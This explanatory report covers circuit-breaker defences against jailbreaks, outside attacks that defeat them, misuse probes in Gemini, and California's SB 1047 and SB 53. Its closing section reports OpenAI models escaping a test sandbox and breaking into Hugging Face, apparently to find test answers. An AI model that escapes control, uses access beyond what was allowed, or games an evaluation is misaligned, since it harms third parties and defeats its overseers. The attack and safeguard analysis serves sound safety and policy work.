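The balance between the losses changes during training. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and *T* was 150. The weights on rerouting and retaining therefore start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. Training first disrupts the harmful activations and then increasingly protects everything else. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, whereas R2D2 took 16 hours on eight.

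When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations shift away from their usual pattern and the text tends to become incoherent. Zou and colleagues found that the shift could happen before the model had written anything, if an attacker had supplied the start of the answer.

### What the paper found

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests, without an attack and under nine kinds of attack, and checked the grader's decisions by hand. The table gives the average success rate over these ten conditions. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and the last column is the share of 500 harmless requests that each model refused.

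| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by about 90% on both models and left chat scores almost unchanged, but Llama-3-8B refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as before. The averages also slightly overstate the protection, because a real attacker would use whichever method works best, and the most successful one still worked 23.3% of the time against the protected Mistral model.

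R2D2 did badly in this comparison, although Zou, Phan and Hendrycks had helped develop it. It was slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used to train it, but much worse on average. Its chat score was 21% below that of Mistral's own chat model. Mazeika and colleagues had measured a smaller gap, 6.0 against 6.5, and concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance. Part of the gap may come from different chat training, because R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral. Even so, CAIS's praise in the review needs qualifying, because R2D2 was a worse chatbot and CAIS's own researchers had surpassed it within months.

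The same training also led a model that reads images to give fewer harmful answers, and a model that uses software tools to take fewer harmful actions. It worked best on the kinds of harm it had covered. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other kinds of harm than training on a broad one.

Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, where the attacker sends one message, and to content that a model should never produce. The second limit matters for security and biology because circuit breakers, like unlearning, block answers for researchers as well as attackers.

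The paper came from Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, CAIS and Carnegie Mellon. Zou and Matt Fredrikson did the work while at Gray Swan, Zico Kolter advised the company, and Hendrycks listed both Gray Swan and CAIS as affiliations. CAIS did not mention Gray Swan when it described the research in its review. Gray Swan's interest in the result is also part of the conflict-of-interest charge that arose over SB 1047. The paper includes results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it had a higher chat score than the original model.

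### "Twenty thousand attempts"

CAIS's most striking evidence came from a jailbreaking competition with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes. According to the review, "it took twenty thousand attempts to jailbreak a model trained with circuit breakers", which implies that someone eventually succeeded.

CAIS did not name the competition or the model, which could have been one of the two in the paper, Cygnet, or something newer. CAIS also did not define an attempt, which could be a single message or a long conversation, and gave no figures for how long the model withstood attacks or how other models performed. Without a comparison, readers can't tell how much of the resistance came from circuit breakers and how much came from other factors, such as participants concentrating on easier targets.

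One success in 20,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005%, but this is not comparable with the paper's 3.8%, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Some of the paper's attacks adjust a prompt many times before the final result is counted. Making 20,000 attempts by hand would be a lot of work for one person, but much less for a computer. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works, others can copy it.

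The competition is therefore decent evidence that people found the model hard to break, but it does not show how hard a determined attacker would find it, especially one who could download the model.

### Outside tests

In July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, by independent researchers Schwinn and Geisler, reported a 100% attack success rate against both models that Zou and colleagues had released. The original paper had reported 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama. Schwinn and Geisler's attack requires direct access to the model's inputs in numerical form, and Zou and colleagues had already called this kind of attack unrealistically strong.

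Schwinn and Geisler's result shows that the original paper overestimated circuit breakers' resistance to this broad type of attack. It is not evidence that circuit breakers are unusually weak, because Schwinn and Geisler broke three other open-weight models just as completely. They agree that the attack is unrealistic for closed models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access required.

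*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) later tested circuit breakers against other attacks on Llama-3-8B. It found that they cut the success rate of one attack from 82% to 6% and that of another from 84% to 32%. Those are large reductions, but the second attack still succeeded almost a third of the time. The test used only 50 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The claim that circuit breakers barely affect ordinary conversation has held up fairly well. *AnchorRep* (2026) retrained Llama-3-8B with the official recipe and found that it lost 0.18 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.05 in the original paper. The model released by Zou and colleagues scored 0.76 points higher than the unprotected model in the same kind of test. The researchers did not find out why, but they used their retrained version because the released model made the method look better than its recipe did.

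For open-weight models, retraining is a more serious problem, as O'Brien and colleagues' tests of circuit breakers showed.

### What developers use now

Large developers increasingly add separate systems to detect misuse. Some are classifiers, models that label conversations as harmful or harmless. When CAISI tested the safeguards of recent Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026, it left these classifiers on wherever the developer had set them up, to match what the public uses.

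Checking every request with a second large model is expensive. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations the main model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the paper's best arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes fewer than 10% of requests to a larger model. This made fewer errors than using the larger model alone, at a small fraction of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

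Kramár and colleagues turned to monitoring because they consider current ways of training a model to refuse insufficiently robust. But the probes they used for monitoring did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

They do cite the circuit breakers paper, but as an example of one type of probe. Zou and colleagues had tested probes as an alternative to their main method, using the same training text. On Llama-3-8B, average success across five conditions (no attack and four kinds of attack) fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the better probe and to 3.1% with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues warned that the attackers in this test did not know about the probe or try to evade it.

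The technique now in Gemini is therefore closer to the paper's second-best method than to circuit breakers. The citation is also weak evidence of influence, since Kramár and colleagues trace probes back to 2016 and draw on several other groups' work. Practical reasons may explain the preference for probes. A company can update a probe without retraining the main model, and can give a clear refusal when the probe flags something, whereas a circuit breaker tends to make the model produce nonsense.

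Those advantages depend on the company running the model itself. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out a probe as easily as an input filter. Circuit breakers, by contrast, are built into the model's parameters, though further training can remove them.

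## Legal duties for developers: SB 1047 and the CAIS Action Fund

Technical safeguards protect the public only if developers use them, and no law required developers to do so. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored. It would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophic misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, California adopted a weaker law, SB 53. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company in July 2026, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

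### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applies to "covered models". Until 2027, the term means models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that costs more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model and becomes its developer.

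A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training takes about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $167 million, so the bill would have covered the model. The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model in the summer of 2024, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

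The bill covered a model only if it met both conditions. If the price of a chip-hour fell to $1, the trillion-parameter model would cost $83 million and the bill would not cover it, although it would be just as dangerous. A state agency could revise the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the dollar threshold could change only with inflation.

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that merely repeated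 a virology textbook.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. It did not define the term, which courts already use in negligence cases to mean the care a sensible person would take in the same position. It required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers is a weak point because an average protocol would look acceptable even if the whole industry were careless.

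### The duties

Before training began, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and make senior staff responsible for following it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The developer also had to be able to shut down training and every copy it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

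Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the state attorney general could demand the full audit report.

The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident was any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for example through theft of the model, a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The bill also protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state. This protection applied to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover, and to cases where the employer had broken no law.

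The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the $167 million model, the limits would be about $17 million and $50 million. Those are modest sums for a company that can afford such a model, so damages and a court order to stop would probably have worried developers more.

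### What the Action Fund did, and the August amendments

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 "with State Sen. Scott Wiener", but Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the bill's author. In California, the author is the legislator who introduces a bill, while a sponsor is an outside group that backs it, lobbies for it and often helps to draft it. The Action Fund's co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action. All three issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) on the day of the veto. CAIS also reported that supporters made more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office and that a petition gathered over 7,000 signatures.

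LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from 19 and 22 August 2024. The changes that month dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and left a smaller board inside an existing agency. They also removed criminal prosecution for perjury over false safety statements. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for negligence before any harm or imminent threat. The standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance", which they feared courts would read as a guarantee, to "reasonable care". The August changes also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which protected small companies that adapt someone else's model.

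Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts concerning. The letter fell some way short of an endorsement, although it was more favorable than anything OpenAI or Meta wrote.

### The argument over the bill

Supporters of the bill, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, argued that very large models could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered such fears speculative. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wanted the law to regulate harmful applications rather than the technology itself. One answer to both is that the bill required developers to test whether their models were dangerous instead of assuming they were. Newsom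 accepted the supporters' concern, writing in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

Events since then partly favour the supporters. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. But nobody has reported damage close to the bill's definition of critical harm.

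Governor Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that a large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic tasks. He was right that smaller models might be dangerous, because cost and computing power are only rough guides to danger. But the thresholds determined who had to run the tests, without certifying that models below them were safe, and lower thresholds would have covered the start-ups that Newsom wanted to protect. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties, so he seems to have accepted size as a criterion.

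The hardest dispute was over whether developers can be held responsible for what others do with their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that most companies the bill would have covered had major reservations, including that compliance would be nearly impossible once a model was public. Meta, which released its models openly, argued that the bill would deter open releases. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued similarly on behalf of academics who depend on open models.

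Supporters could reply that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to succeed in preventing every harm, and that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. This only partly answers Meta's objection. Retraining can undo both unlearning and circuit breakers, so a court might conclude that keeping a dangerous model's parameters private was the only reasonable precaution. Whether that would be a flaw in the bill or its purpose depends on how dangerous one expects open models to become.

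The final wording also handled cheap retraining badly. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for $1,000. This may have been a drafting error, and a court could still have found that the original model "materially enabled" any harm done with the copy.

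Finally, opponents questioned whether a state should act before Congress. OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should set such rules, and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom disagreed with his allies on this point, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it. Wiener argued that it only codified commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

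Later evidence has supported that argument. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, saying in its statement on the veto that it "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

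### The "broad bipartisan coalition"

CAIS wrote in its review that "a broad bipartisan coalition" had supported SB 1047. "Broad" is fair, since supporters included over 70 academics, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several unions, over 180 artists and the National Organization for Women.

"Bipartisan" is a stretch. All four of the bill's listed authors were Democrats. The Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the Assembly's yes votes. Republicans held nine of the 40 Senate seats, so the 30–9 vote looks very much like a party-line split. The opposition could more fairly be called bipartisan, since it included Republican legislators and prominent Democrats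 in Congress, as well as business groups.

CAIS also counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, although answering a survey does not make someone a member. The figure appears to come from a poll that David Binder Research conducted for CAIS. The poll question covered the most popular-sounding part of the bill, requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, and did not mention liability, audits or effects on open models.

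The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, responded with its own poll, which found only 28% in favour and 46% against. Respondents had first been told that the law could fine small start-ups for disobeying state bureaucrats. That wording was worse than CAIS's, because the bill's thresholds exempted nearly every small start-up. The 49-point gap in support between the two polls suggests that most people had no settled opinion of the bill. Californians probably liked the idea of safety tests, but the polls are not good evidence that three-quarters of them supported SB 1047.

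### Gray Swan and the money behind the campaign

In July 2024 Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, the AI security company behind much of the circuit breakers work, while his organisation was sponsoring SB 1047, a bill that would increase demand for such companies' services. The bill would have required developers to test and protect their models and hire auditors, so Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that it shaped the bill's text. Hendrycks replied that he would give up his stake in the company, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their AI investments too.

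Selling the shares removed his incentive from then on, but he had held them while the Action Fund was promoting the bill. CAIS would have done better to disclose the interest before a critic did.

Other critics objected that AI safety advocacy presents itself as a public movement but depends on a few wealthy technology donors, some of whom also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a major donor to AI safety groups, appeared on a panel with Hendrycks at the Action Fund's Washington launch. The critics' theory is that costly rules protect established companies from new competitors. It fits SB 1047 poorly, because the bill's burdens fell on those companies, and most of them fought it. The complaint about dependence on a few donors is fairer, but it applies at least as strongly to opponents funded by companies with a direct commercial stake.

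### The Action Fund in Congress

The Action Fund's work in Washington was more bipartisan than its work in California. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Representative French Hill, a Republican, spoke at the fund's launch in July 2024.

CAIS wrote that the fund "successfully advocated for $10M" for the US AI Safety Institute by organising a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. The sum is right, though it was a ceiling. The spending law of March 2024 allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, to use up to $10 million for it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had also pushed for the money. The letter may have helped, but nobody can tell how much.

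The fund also organised and co-led a letter asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work, which CAIS says more than 80 technology organisations signed. CAIS did not claim that Congress had agreed. The letter is evidence that the fund could gather allies, including companies that would never have supported SB 1047.

### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on the most capable models. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Their 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks the disclosures. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill, to follow this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

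Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. The table compares the bill with SB 1047.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Publish and follow | Kept |
| Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Required | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
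| Outside audits | Yearly | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days, for a narrower range of incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Kept for fewer people |
| Penalties | Up to 10% or 30% of training computation cost | Up to $1 million per violation |

The largest loss is the duty of care. Under SB 1047, a company could follow its own protocol fully and still be liable if the protocol was inadequate, whereas under SB 53 it mainly has to publish its plan and follow it. Late amendments also narrowed who could use the whistleblower protections, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes.

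Other states followed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53 but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law. Although the American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

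The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but rejected it in July, as the California Attorney General noted. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force.

The Action Fund contributed indirectly to SB 53. It did not sponsor the bill, although Encode and Economic Security California Action did. Its earlier campaign helped bring the subject to Newsom's attention, and he wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats. Without that fight, there would probably have been no expert group and no SB 53 in 2025, but the experts and Wiener shaped the text of SB 53 more than CAIS did.

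### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

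SB 1047 might well have required a report. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, and its reporting duty had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm. The duty would have started only once OpenAI knew what had happened. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then, so a faster report would have informed the state but not prevented any harm.

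Wiener told KQED soon after the hack that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September, he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair-competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It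 wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit gives some support to critics who thought California could police AI companies without SB 1047, though no court has yet ruled on the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted summaries. SB 1047 would have given the state access it lacks, by entitling the attorney general to OpenAI's full safety protocol and a yearly independent audit without going to court first.
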